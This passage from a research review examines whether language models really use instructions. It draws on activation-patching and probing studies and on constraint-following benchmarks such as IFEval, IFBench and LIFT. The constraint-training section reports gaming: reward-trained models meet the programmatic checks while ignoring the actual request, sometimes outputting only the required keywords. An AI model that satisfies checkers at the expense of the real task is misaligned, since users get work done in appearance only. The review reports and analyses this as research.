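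Adding an instruction vector to a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 most influential attention heads for instructions with the 20 for demonstrations. The two lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Two random lists would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance, but most of the heads differ. The top demonstration heads also had larger individual effects, which suggests that the model spreads information from an instruction over more heads.

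In three of the four main models, adding both vectors worked better than adding either one alone. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for which the chosen layer was a poor place to add them. Adding the same vector twice sometimes helped just as much, so some of the benefit must come from a stronger push towards the task rather than from different information in the two vectors.

Because a model handles instructions and demonstrations through separate sets of heads, it may use the demonstrations well while making little use of the instruction. This matters for interpreting earlier tests, many of which put both in the same prompt.

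### What tuning changes

Instruction vectors were more effective in tuned models than in base models. In OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published a version after each training stage, they improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on preferred responses, but hardly changed after reinforcement learning. Davidson's group takes this as evidence that following instructions requires post-training, unlike learning from demonstrations. Their own accuracy figures for prompts with real instructions suggest a smaller difference:

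| Model | Base, no instruction | Base, with instruction | Tuned, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.3% | 71.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8% | 58.2% | 77.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 16.9% | 82.4% | 83.6% |

These figures are averages over the five best instructions for each model, so they overstate how reliably a model follows an arbitrary instruction. Still, the base OLMo model did almost as well as the tuned version despite its weaker instruction vectors, so a weak vector does not show that a model ignores instructions. The response-ranking test also suggested that base models already connect instructions with suitable responses.

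Davidson and colleagues also added vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models. This greatly raised accuracy in three base models, nearly to the level of the tuned versions with the same vectors, but it had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy in the Llama 3.2 models. Where it worked, the base model could already do the task once it received the tuned model's representation of it. This supports the idea that tuning changes how a model infers the task more than its ability to do it, at least for simple tasks.

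### One task, several prompts

This method can miss what heads have in common across prompts. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) selected heads by the words their outputs favour. In the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, some heads favoured "opposite" and "reverse" when the task was to give an antonym. Another favoured "cities" when the task was to name a capital and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. On average, 73% of the selected heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations.

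This figure is compatible with the overlap of four heads in 20, because the two groups selected heads differently. Davidson's group chose heads by their effect on the answer. Yang's group counted a head if one of its ten top-ranked words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. This second criterion is lenient and does not require the head to affect the answer.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested the effect separately by copying the heads' average outputs into prompts that gave only the input, such as "Japan:", and multiplying them to strengthen the signal. This raised accuracy by similar amounts whether the outputs came from instructions or demonstrations. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect on naming its capital. Across 17 tasks, the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, so other parts of the model must account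 for most of the performance on some tasks.

The same heads help explain why a model may fail with one wording and succeed with another. For example, a model that could name Dodge as the maker of the Bluesmobile sometimes gave the title of the film the car appears in instead. When an answer was wrong, fewer of these heads were active and their outputs were weaker. Yang's group corrected some failures by replacing the heads' outputs with stronger ones from successful prompts. In those cases the model had the ability to do the task, but the prompt had not activated that ability strongly enough.

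*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes a similar competition in robot policies called world action models. Suppose training has made object B the usual target but the instruction names object A. The paper treats the activation for each object as its visual content v plus any tags. A prior tag P is attached to B, and an instruction tag I to whichever object the instruction names. The difference between the activations for A and B is then:

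- (v_A − v_B) − P + I when the instruction names A
- (v_A − v_B) − P − I when the instruction names B

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2I, so changing only the instruction isolates its contribution. Moving P to the requested object and strengthening I each made the policy follow the instruction much more often. The policy therefore represented the instruction even when it reached for the wrong object, but the habit from training outweighed the instruction.

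### The end of the instruction

Function vectors come from the last token of a prompt, after the model has processed both instruction and input. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of the task before the model reaches the input. They used base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and built pairs of tasks with identical inputs. In one pair, the model has to give either the comparative or the antonym of an adjective. In the other, it has to give an animal's typical colour or say whether the animal can fly.

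Their main method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They first ran the model on a full prompt and saved the activation at the instruction's final punctuation mark. They then replaced the instruction with a meaningless filler token and overwrote the filler's activation with the saved one. The input did not change, so any improvement had to come from the instruction. The correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, most clearly when they patched particular layers. By the end of the instruction, the model had evidently formed a representation that could affect how it handled the input.

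The correct answer can rise in rank even when the model has not chosen it. For the question about flying, a representation that made both "yes" and "no" more likely would also raise the rank of the correct one. The adjective pair is better evidence because both tasks call for an adjective, although comparatives have a recognisable form.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that patching two layers at once often helped more than the two separate effects added together:

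f(layers i and j) ≥ f(layer i) + f(layer j)

Here f is the improvement in the correct answer's score. The effects of the layers are therefore nonlinear, and testing one layer at a time can make the instruction's representation seem less important than it is. The choice of measure could create part of this pattern. The group mainly used the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.1 for tenth, so going from tenth place to first adds 0.9, while going from 100th to tenth adds only 0.09. But the 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern in the raw scores they give each token, which don't have this problem.

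The group proposes that the instruction's representation selects which later heads process the input. In the 1-billion-parameter models, they traced routes from the instruction's last token to the answer and found similar heads active in the early layers but different ones in the later layers. They did this tracing without intervening on the models, and followed only the tokens that each head attended to most. As with the language agents, attention alone does not establish what determines the answer. The group also claims that this selection requires instruction tuning, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that patching helped the base models too.

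### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers often train a linear probe, a small classifier, to identify the task from a model's activations. Bigoulaeva's group wrote 200 rephrasings of each instruction, and their probe identified the task more than 98% of the time in both base and tuned models. This shows that the activations contain information about the task, but not that the model uses it. The probe has its own weights, fitted to find this information, and the model's later layers may not respond to it. Instructions for different tasks, such as those about colour and flight, also contain different words, which could be enough for a probe to tell them apart.

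In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 base models with 4 to 27 billion parameters demonstrations of simple tasks in a question-and-answer format. Probes could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at every marker of the format, including the letter "Q" and the line breaks. But when they copied these activations into prompts without demonstrations, usually only those from the colon just before the answer made the model do the task, while those from most other markers restored almost no accuracy.

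A model may still use information that fails to transfer. On two counting tasks, even the activations at the final colon recovered less than half the accuracy the models reached with 32 demonstrations. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may spread such tasks over several tokens or layers, in which case copying a single activation would not be enough.

Steering a model can also succeed where reading the answer from its layers fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models and tried to read the correct answer from each layer by applying the model's output step early. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked although the answer was not readable at any layer. In only three, the answer was readable but the vector did not work. A more flexible probe could read the answer in five of the ten cases, so a failure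 to find information may be due to the method used. Nadaf also looked for the answer rather than the task, and a model can represent the task before it has worked out the answer.

To show that a model uses a representation, an experimenter has to change it and observe the effect on the answer. Todd's group inserted a representation of the task where the task was missing. This shows that the model can act on the representation, but it does not prove that the model normally does so, especially when the inserted signal is unusually strong. Removing the representation from an ordinary prompt tests whether the model needs it there. The best test keeps the input fixed and replaces one instruction's representation with another's. If the representation from "Translate this review" makes a model translate a review it would otherwise have classified, the model uses that representation to determine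 the task.

### Evidence for instruction use in simple tasks

These results suggest that models use instructions rather than shortcuts for tasks such as giving antonyms or naming capitals. The intervention evidence for instructions comes mostly from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The experiments with demonstrations, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, support the view that models also infer tasks from examples. The attention heads involved are partly separate, which suggests that a single model can both follow instructions and infer tasks from examples.

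The results cannot show how often a model uses its instructions, because both Todd's and Davidson's groups studied successful cases, building their vectors from prompts that the model answered correctly. Davidson's group also left out several classification datasets, including those for sentiment and news topics, because the written instructions often did not specify the answer format. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about classification with familiar labels, where earlier tests gave the most reason to suspect shortcuts.

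It is also unclear how much of an instruction's meaning these representations capture. Because the antonym instructions vary in wording, the vectors are unlikely to depend on one keyword, but a model could still respond to a group of related words. A stricter test would compare "Give the antonym" with "Give any word except the antonym". If activations from each instruction made the model produce antonyms for the same input, the model would be responding to the instruction's topic rather than its full meaning.

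## Generalisation to new tasks and new constraints

Some tasks, such as giving an antonym or naming a capital city, have probably appeared many times in a model's pretraining data. Researchers first tested whether instruction following extends beyond such familiar requests by keeping whole tasks out of training. Newer tests combine an ordinary task with an unusual requirement, such as writing a recipe without using any word twice.

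### Results on held-out tasks

Instruction tuning improved the results of FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct on held-out tasks, but such tasks can have much in common with the training tasks. For example, developers might hold out natural language inference but train on paraphrase detection. Both tasks present two sentences and ask a yes-or-no question. A model that answers "yes" whenever the two sentences have similar content would beat chance on inference without using the question. Wei and colleagues removed the paraphrase datasets for this reason, but a model can still learn the label words from yes-or-no questions on any subject.

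Yin and colleagues' models had evidently learned labels in this way, since they needed a list of permitted answers only when the labels were new. A good score on a held-out task therefore shows that something carried over from training, but this may be the use of instructions or only a familiar way of answering.

### Twenty-five constraints that a program can check

Constraints on the output, such as a minimum length, are harder for a model to guess. The topic of sleep does not suggest that a blog post should have at least 400 words, so a model that reliably meets this requirement must be using the instruction.

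Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues built IFEval on this idea in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three constraints, drawn from 25 types. Each type is a template with gaps, and a short program checks whether the response meets the constraint. For the blog post, the test stores the relation "at least" and the number 400, and the program counts the words. Other types require certain keywords, a response entirely in lower case, or valid JSON. Under the strictest measure, a response passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. A looser version first removes opening and closing lines and some formatting, so that a polite introduction does not cause a failure. The programs check only the constraints, so a long enough text on another topic would also pass the word-count check.

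IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, so developers can easily produce training examples of each. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, point out that the technical report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B describes attaching constraints from IFEval's list to synthetic instructions. They add that leading models with as few as 2 billion parameters now score over 80% on IFEval. A model with that score does use the instruction, at least for constraints like these, but it may have learned a separate response to each type and have no general ability to follow new kinds of constraint.

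### Fifty-eight new ones

To test for a more general ability, Pyatkin and colleagues created IFBench, which has 58 constraint types that are not in IFEval. Some came from language model users whom they asked what they had tried, and they wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They attached the constraints to 300 prompts from real conversations that had never been public, with at most two constraints per prompt. People then checked that each constraint suited its prompt. Some examples are:

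- Include exactly a given number of numbers in the response.
- Maintain a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.
- Use only words whose length is a prime number.
- Start each sentence with the last word of the one before.
- Put an emoji at the end of every sentence.
- Copy a given span of words from the prompt.

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, and even the models that Pyatkin and colleagues later trained for the purpose did not beat it.

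### Training on some constraints and testing on others

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraint types for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, programs check which constraints each response meets, and training makes the better responses in the group more likely. IFEval therefore tests constraints that the model has practised, while IFBench is meant to test new ones.

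They applied this method to Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, starting from the version that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred responses. The table shows percentages before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, counting constraints | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench, format constraints | 35.2 | 64.3 |
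| IFBench, word constraints | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, sentence constraints | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (ordinary requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench is large, but some of the new constraints closely resemble those in IFTrain. One, placing a keyword at a specified word position in a specified sentence, appears in both. The palindrome constraint requires one palindrome in IFTrain and ten in IFBench. Both also require copying a span of text, which the model locates by counting characters in IFTrain and words in IFBench. Other IFBench constraints, such as the prime-length rule, have no close match in IFTrain. Held-out constraints can therefore share features with the training data, as held-out tasks can, and the average score combines the close matches with the rest.

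Several experiments with Tülu varied the training data while keeping the tests the same. In one, Pyatkin and colleagues attached up to six constraints to each training prompt. Training with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. A prompt with six constraints may force the model to check each one separately, since no standard type of response is likely to satisfy them all.

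Another experiment varied the range of numbers in the training constraints. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well or better. The models had therefore learned the constraint partly for the numbers they had practised with, rather than fully learning what "at most" means.

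They also left out one category of IFEval's constraints at a time. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out letter case or format constraints made almost no difference, and the model still reached 89.65%. But before this training Tülu already met 82.9% of the case constraints and 94.2% of the format ones, compared with 68.6% for length, so it had less to learn about case and format. The result therefore may not show that skill with them carries over from other constraints.

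When training combined the 29 constraint types in IFTrain with between 5 and 25 of IFEval's, IFEval scores were highest with all 25. IFBench scores depended much less on how many of IFEval's types were included in training. The training method also affected scores on the two tests differently. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, without having it generate new ones during training. Reinforcement learning with the same prompts and checks beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval, but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6% to 29.3%). With 300 prompts, the IFBench difference could easily be due to chance.

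The best results on new constraints came from base models that learned to reason in writing before answering. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, scored 54.1% on IFBench, compared with Tülu's 44.6%, although it scored lower on IFEval. Training from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B gave 53.7%, and training from the instruction-tuned version gave 45.9%. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the reasoning. However, the models differed both in their starting point and in whether they reasoned, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference helped.

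### When the constraint crowds out the task

The fall on AlpacaEval shows a drawback of this training. A program that checks constraints gives full marks to a response that meets them, even if it ignores the rest of the prompt. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, several highlighted passages, and keywords such as "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned the flowers.

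Such a model responds to one part of the instruction at the expense of another. When GPT-4.1 judged responses against the prompts with the constraints removed, it preferred those from before the training. To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a score S from a reward model, which estimates how good people would find a response. The final reward F depends on the constraint reward V as follows:

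- F = V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- F = V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- F = V if V is 0 or less

This kept AlpacaEval at 31.6%, close to where it started. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, and IFEval did stay at 86.1%. But IFBench was only 30%, so about three quarters of the 19-point gain on new constraints was lost. This run was also shorter and used half as many responses per prompt, so the reward may not be the only cause. Still, part of the original gain may have come from sacrificing the task, which makes almost any constraint easier to meet.

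Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, rewarded models for meeting a broader set of constraints. They collected about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, covering length, keywords, format, content and style. Programs check the first three, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judges the other two. Training a version of Tülu 3 that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning raised its strict IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5%.

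The model improved on most types of constraint in IFEval, including some outside the five kinds in the training data, though it improved more on those five. It showed no clear gain on rules about how a response starts and ends, or on the required language, where it already scored 100%. The training data contained only single requests in English, but the model also got better in multilingual conversations (from 40.3% to 54.0% in the third turn) and at following system prompts (from 33.2% to 54.7%).

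Peng and colleagues then removed parts of the reward. CFBench, the second test in the table, uses a language model to judge a wide range of requirements:

| What the reward covers | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 63 |
| Length, keywords and format | 74.7 | 59 |
| Content and style | 76.2 | 73 |
| All five | 84.5 | 72 |

Rewarding only content and style raised the IFEval score by almost eight points, even though IFEval checks things like length and keywords. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training on one kind of constraint can improve another. However, rewarding only constraints that a program can check lowered the CFBench score. This difference may come partly from the data. About 78% of the constraints concern content or style, so a reward that excludes them leaves out most of each instruction.

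VerIF also raised the AlpacaEval score of an earlier version of Tülu from 7.9% to 22.0%, whereas the training by Pyatkin and colleagues lowered a later version's score from 33.5% to 21.3%. The two versions ended up at about the same level, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The earlier version had never been trained on preferred responses and had more room to improve. The two studies' scores are also not fully comparable, since Pyatkin and colleagues measured the earlier version at 12.4% rather than 7.9%.

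*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of training data using the same model. Each task is to write a document on a given topic, and most constraints apply to only one section. For example, the section on the history of the ice hockey world championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and describe the first official tournament. A language model judges whether the required content is present. Content and other constraints within the sections make up 90% of the score, so a response that meets only the formal requirements gets almost no points.

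They trained Qwen2.5 7B for 180 steps on either IFTrain or their own LIFT-Train. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are tests of requests that people wrote, with answers judged largely by a language model:

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
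| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

As the model trained on IFTrain, its median response length fell from 114 words to 28.5, and then to 18 by step 390. Some responses contained only the required words. Training on LIFT-Train did not cause this collapse, even in a version that, like IFTrain, placed constraints on the whole text. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that rewarding content protects against the collapse, although the two datasets also differ in topic.

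However, neither training set produced broad gains. LIFT-Train raised scores on LIFT-Bench by 40 points, but on none of the other four tests by more than about one. IFTrain added 16 points on IFBench and less than 3 on LIFT-Bench. Goldstein and colleagues describe IFTrain as designed to mimic the constraints of IFEval and IFBench, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues count IFBench as a test of new constraints. If IFBench is closely related to IFTrain, the 16-point gain is weak evidence of generalisation, and the results on tests less like IFTrain are better evidence.

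### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap between scores on IFEval and IFBench as a sign that most models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints. But they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. A person who can easily write 400 words about sleep would struggle to do it using only words of two, three, five or seven letters, and this wouldn't mean they had overfitted to word counts. The study doesn't report how well people do on either test, so the gap could come from unfamiliarity, difficulty or both.

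Changing the training provides better evidence, because the difficulty of the test stays the same. Tülu met 7.0% of the word constraints before training and 48.1% afterwards. A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore meet many of these constraints, but had lacked training on similar ones. The experiment with separate number ranges also supports the claim that the models overfit, since they did worse when only the numbers used in training changed.

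Difficulty also affects how well models meet new constraints. Even after training on 54 other constraint types, Tülu failed most of the sentence constraints in IFBench, while it met about 90% or more in every reported category of IFEval. Part of the difficulty is satisfying the constraint while doing the task. Pyatkin and colleagues also tested a version in which the model first answers the request and then, in a later turn, rewrites its answer to meet the constraint. After training on single requests, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.7% in this version and 45.9% in the ordinary one. But the model trained from the Qwen2.5 base scored slightly lower with the separate turn, so separating the steps does not always help.

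A more direct test would match each new constraint with a familiar one that people find equally hard. If models still did worse on the new constraints, difficulty could not explain the gap.

### Ten versions of the same prompt

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept IFEval's constraint types and changed the prompts only slightly. They began with 48 prompts that set a length and asked Qwen3-8B for every length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though the second limit is more generous.

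For their main test, IFEval++, they gave each of the 541 prompts nine relatives, three of each kind:

- The rewording expresses the same request differently.
- The distractor version adds a further requirement that is compatible with the original ones. The test still checks only the originals.
- The reconfigured version changes a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or places the same requirement in a different task.

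A language model wrote the new prompts, and another checked them for errors. The measure, reliable@k, counts a group of k prompts as a success only if the model passes all of them:

reliable@k = 1 if all k responses pass, and 0 otherwise

The reported figure is the average over the groups. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of the groups. For the small Qwen3-0.6B, the rates were 58.0% and 22.2%. The rankings also changed, with Gemma 3 27B moving from 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts to 7th when models had to pass all ten versions.

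These falls look large partly because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). It did better, at 78.4%, because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. The fall therefore shows that a user who succeeds with one version cannot count on succeeding with all the others, but it does not show that changing a prompt makes GPT-5 worse on average.

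Rewording was the easiest kind of change for GPT-5 to handle. It passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of the groups. The corresponding figures were 88.7% for the reconfigured versions and 86.5% for the distractor versions. Most other models showed a similar pattern, so these models do not depend heavily on the exact wording of IFEval's prompts. They have more trouble when the response itself has to change or when they have one more thing to keep in mind.

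Dong and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts a model would fail. If models succeeded mainly on familiar wording, they should do better on prompts to which they assign a high probability. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5 7B, a prompt's probability predicted success no better than chance. A classifier using the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its response, ranked a successful prompt above a failed one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

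A model that failed one version often still had the ability to pass it. When Qwen3-4B had three attempts at each prompt and a program picked out a passing response, it passed all ten versions more often than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the study, with one attempt per prompt. *Inverse IFEval* found something similar for unconventional instructions.

### Scores in 2026

The claim that leading models score below 50% on IFBench is out of date. Ai2, the institute that created the benchmark, published newer results in May 2026 from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

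| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (reasoning) | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

A later version of Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranks Grok 4.3 at its medium setting first, at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. On 300 prompts, that lead is about one response. The gap of more than 20 points between the Grok and Claude models is far too large to be due to chance.

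These scores settle part of the argument about difficulty, because they show that current models can meet most of the constraints. They are less informative about overfitting. IFBench, its checking programs and the related training data have been public since 2025, so a developer can now train for it as others did for IFEval. A model that scores 83% may have a general ability to meet new constraints, or it may have been trained on these particular ones.

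Differences between developers suggest that training affects IFBench scores more than overall ability does. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index in May, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, but scored 15 to 23 points below them on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that scores cluster by model family. He thinks developers put most of their effort into coding and tool use, which does little to improve this kind of instruction following.

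Some evidence suggests that IFBench measures more than performance on its own 58 constraints. In its comparison with IFBench, *ComplexIF* (2026) tested seven open models in longer conversations with several constraints.

 

The models ranked in much the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.82 on IFBench's strictest measure and at least 0.93 on its other three. But each model's score on the harder test was only 46 to 67% of its IFBench score. Conversation length, from 4 to 10 user turns, made no difference.

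LIFT-Bench gives a further view of models from 2026. Goldstein and colleagues tested them on documents with separate constraints for each section, and on documents where every constraint applies to the whole text, as in IFEval and IFBench. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Model | Constraints per section | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
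| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models could follow dozens of constraints when each applied to a particular section. Adding constraints elsewhere in the document hardly affected how well Kimi K3 or Claude Opus 4.8 handled a given section, while GPT-5 nano's performance fell by about 5.5% with each step up in constraint density. This is good evidence of instruction use, because a model that followed a general habit could not write one section in German and the next in English on request.

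The scores for constraints on the whole text are harder to explain, because most models did worse there despite having far fewer constraints to meet, and the small GPT-5 nano did as well as GPT-5.5. Some of this may come from the scoring, since the judge model agreed only moderately with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is full agreement). The models also ranked differently in the two columns, so a ranking based on one way of stating constraints may not hold for another.

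## Training methods that tie the response to the instruction

Reinforcement learning on verifiable constraints rewards a response for meeting its own instruction but does not check whether it would have been wrong under a different one. Other training methods include this comparison. Some give the same input many instructions, some train the model to predict the instruction from the response, and some contrast right and wrong pairings of instructions with responses, as TPNLL did for language agents.

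### Many instructions for each input

Most instruction collections pair each instruction with many inputs. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes models too sensitive to the input, so that they miss explicit requirements such as a word limit. Their dataset, MUFFIN, instead pairs each of its 1,463 inputs with an average of 46 instructions, for about 68,000 examples. By the bound derived earlier, an input with 46 equally common instructions leaves about 5.5 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, compared with 0.14 bits for the film reviews that almost always came with a sentiment request. Training can therefore reward the model much more for reading the instruction.

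They took inputs from Super-NaturalInstructions and from Dolma, a collection of pretraining text. ChatGPT tended to produce unrelated tasks when asked directly for instructions that suited an input, so they had it list the text's facets first and then write instructions with each facet as a hint. For a mixed film review, the facets might include praise for the actors and a complaint about the plot, and the instructions might be to name what the reviewer liked or to rewrite the complaint politely. GPT-4 also picked out existing human-written task definitions that fitted the input. ChatGPT then wrote the responses.

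Because ChatGPT wrote few classification tasks, Lou's group converted some of the other examples into classification tasks. ChatGPT added wrong answers to the right one, and the new instruction was to choose the right answer from these options. The options had random letters, numbers or symbols as labels.

The MUFFIN paper fine-tuned T5 models on MUFFIN and on eight other datasets, most of them written by language models, and averaged each model's scores on four benchmarks. With 3 billion parameters, the model trained on MUFFIN scored 37.1, compared with 32.7 for the best of the other eight. With 11 billion, the scores were 44.6 and 36.6. Training on the human-written Super-NaturalInstructions gave higher averages (40.0 and 48.6), though one of the four benchmarks is the Super-NaturalInstructions test set. Human raters, who rejected any answer that broke an explicit requirement, accepted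 41.8% of the MUFFIN model's answers and 34.4% of the answers from the best of the other eight.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of giving each input many instructions, because the datasets also differ in their texts, tasks and quality. In a smaller experiment with equal amounts of data, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 without the converted classification tasks and 41.2 with them. Practice with unfamiliar answer labels may therefore explain much of MUFFIN's advantage. Mixing MUFFIN with Super-NaturalInstructions gave a lower score than MUFFIN alone, which Lou and colleagues attribute to combining two designs. This is puzzling, since Super-NaturalInstructions alone had scored higher than MUFFIN. A cleaner experiment would keep the instructions and the number of examples the same and vary only how many instructions share an input.

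### Arbitrary symbols as labels

MUFFIN's random option labels make it harder for a model to succeed by learning a few familiar answers. Symbol tuning applies the same idea to ordinary classification data by replacing the label words with arbitrary symbols. For example, the demonstrations might label favourable reviews "4817" and unfavourable ones "plum". The labels then give no hint of the task, so if the prompt also has no instruction, the model can work out the answer only from the demonstrations.

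*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) applied symbol tuning to four instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models with 8 to 540 billion parameters, using 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols. The symbol-tuned models were better at learning new tasks from demonstrations, especially when the prompt lacked an instruction or meaningful labels. They also improved on algorithmic tasks. Instruction tuning had made the models worse at following demonstrations with swapped labels, and symbol tuning restored this ability on some datasets.

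These gains show that the models got better at inferring the task, not at using the instruction. Symbol tuning removes one shortcut, the familiar label, but rewards the model for reading the demonstrations instead. The same data could be used to train models to use instructions if the instruction stated what the symbols mean and the demonstrations were left out, as in the earlier tests with neutral and swapped labels. Testing models on prompts where the instruction and the demonstrations disagree would show whether symbol tuning makes them less likely to follow the instruction.

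### Predicting the instruction from the answer

A classification model normally scores each permitted answer by its probability given the instruction and the input. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*, reversed this. Their model reads the input x and a candidate answer l, computes how likely the instruction I is, and chooses the answer that makes it most likely. Bayes' rule relates the two scores:

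P(l | I, x) = P(I | x, l) × P(l | x) / P(I | x)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the choice. Ye and colleagues also drop P(l | x), treating all answers as equally likely before the model sees the instruction. They describe this as a simplification, but it has a useful side effect. P(l | x) is the prediction of a model that knows only the input, so a preference for familiar answers will show up in it. An invented inference question shows the difference:

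| Candidate answer | P(l given x) | P(I given x and l) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| "maybe" | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

Ordinary scoring uses the product and selects "yes", mainly because the model has often given that answer before. Flipped scoring uses only the middle column of probabilities and selects "maybe". In theory, it ranks the answers by log P(l | I, x) − log P(l | x), the quantity that LangForce is designed to increase in robot policies.

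Training the model only to predict the instruction led to a new shortcut. The model produced the instruction whether or not the answer was right for the input. This makes sense, because a film review alone makes a question about its sentiment likely, so the model could get a low loss without checking the answer. Ye's group therefore added an unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for predicting the instruction after a wrong answer:

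L = −Σₜ log P(Iₜ | x, l_right, I_<t) − λ Σₜ log(1 − P(Iₜ | x, l_wrong, I_<t))

Here Iₜ is the instruction's token at position t, I_<t is the tokens before it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 after the wrong answer adds about 2.3 to the second sum before weighting, while a token given 0.1 adds about 0.11. To get a low total loss, the model has to predict the instruction after the right answer but not after the wrong one. Removing the penalty significantly reduced performance, but adding a similar penalty to an ordinary model made it worse at classification, so the penalty alone does not explain the gains.

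The fairest comparison is with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter T5 model that Ye and colleagues trained on the same 20 datasets for the same number of steps:

| Test | Possible answers | Ordinary | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tasks from BIG-bench, average | Mostly new | 43.8 | 48.6 |
| RTE (inference) | "yes", "no" | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| CB (inference) | "yes", "no", "maybe" | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| ANLI, first round (inference) | "yes", "no", "maybe" | 30.2 | 33.9 |

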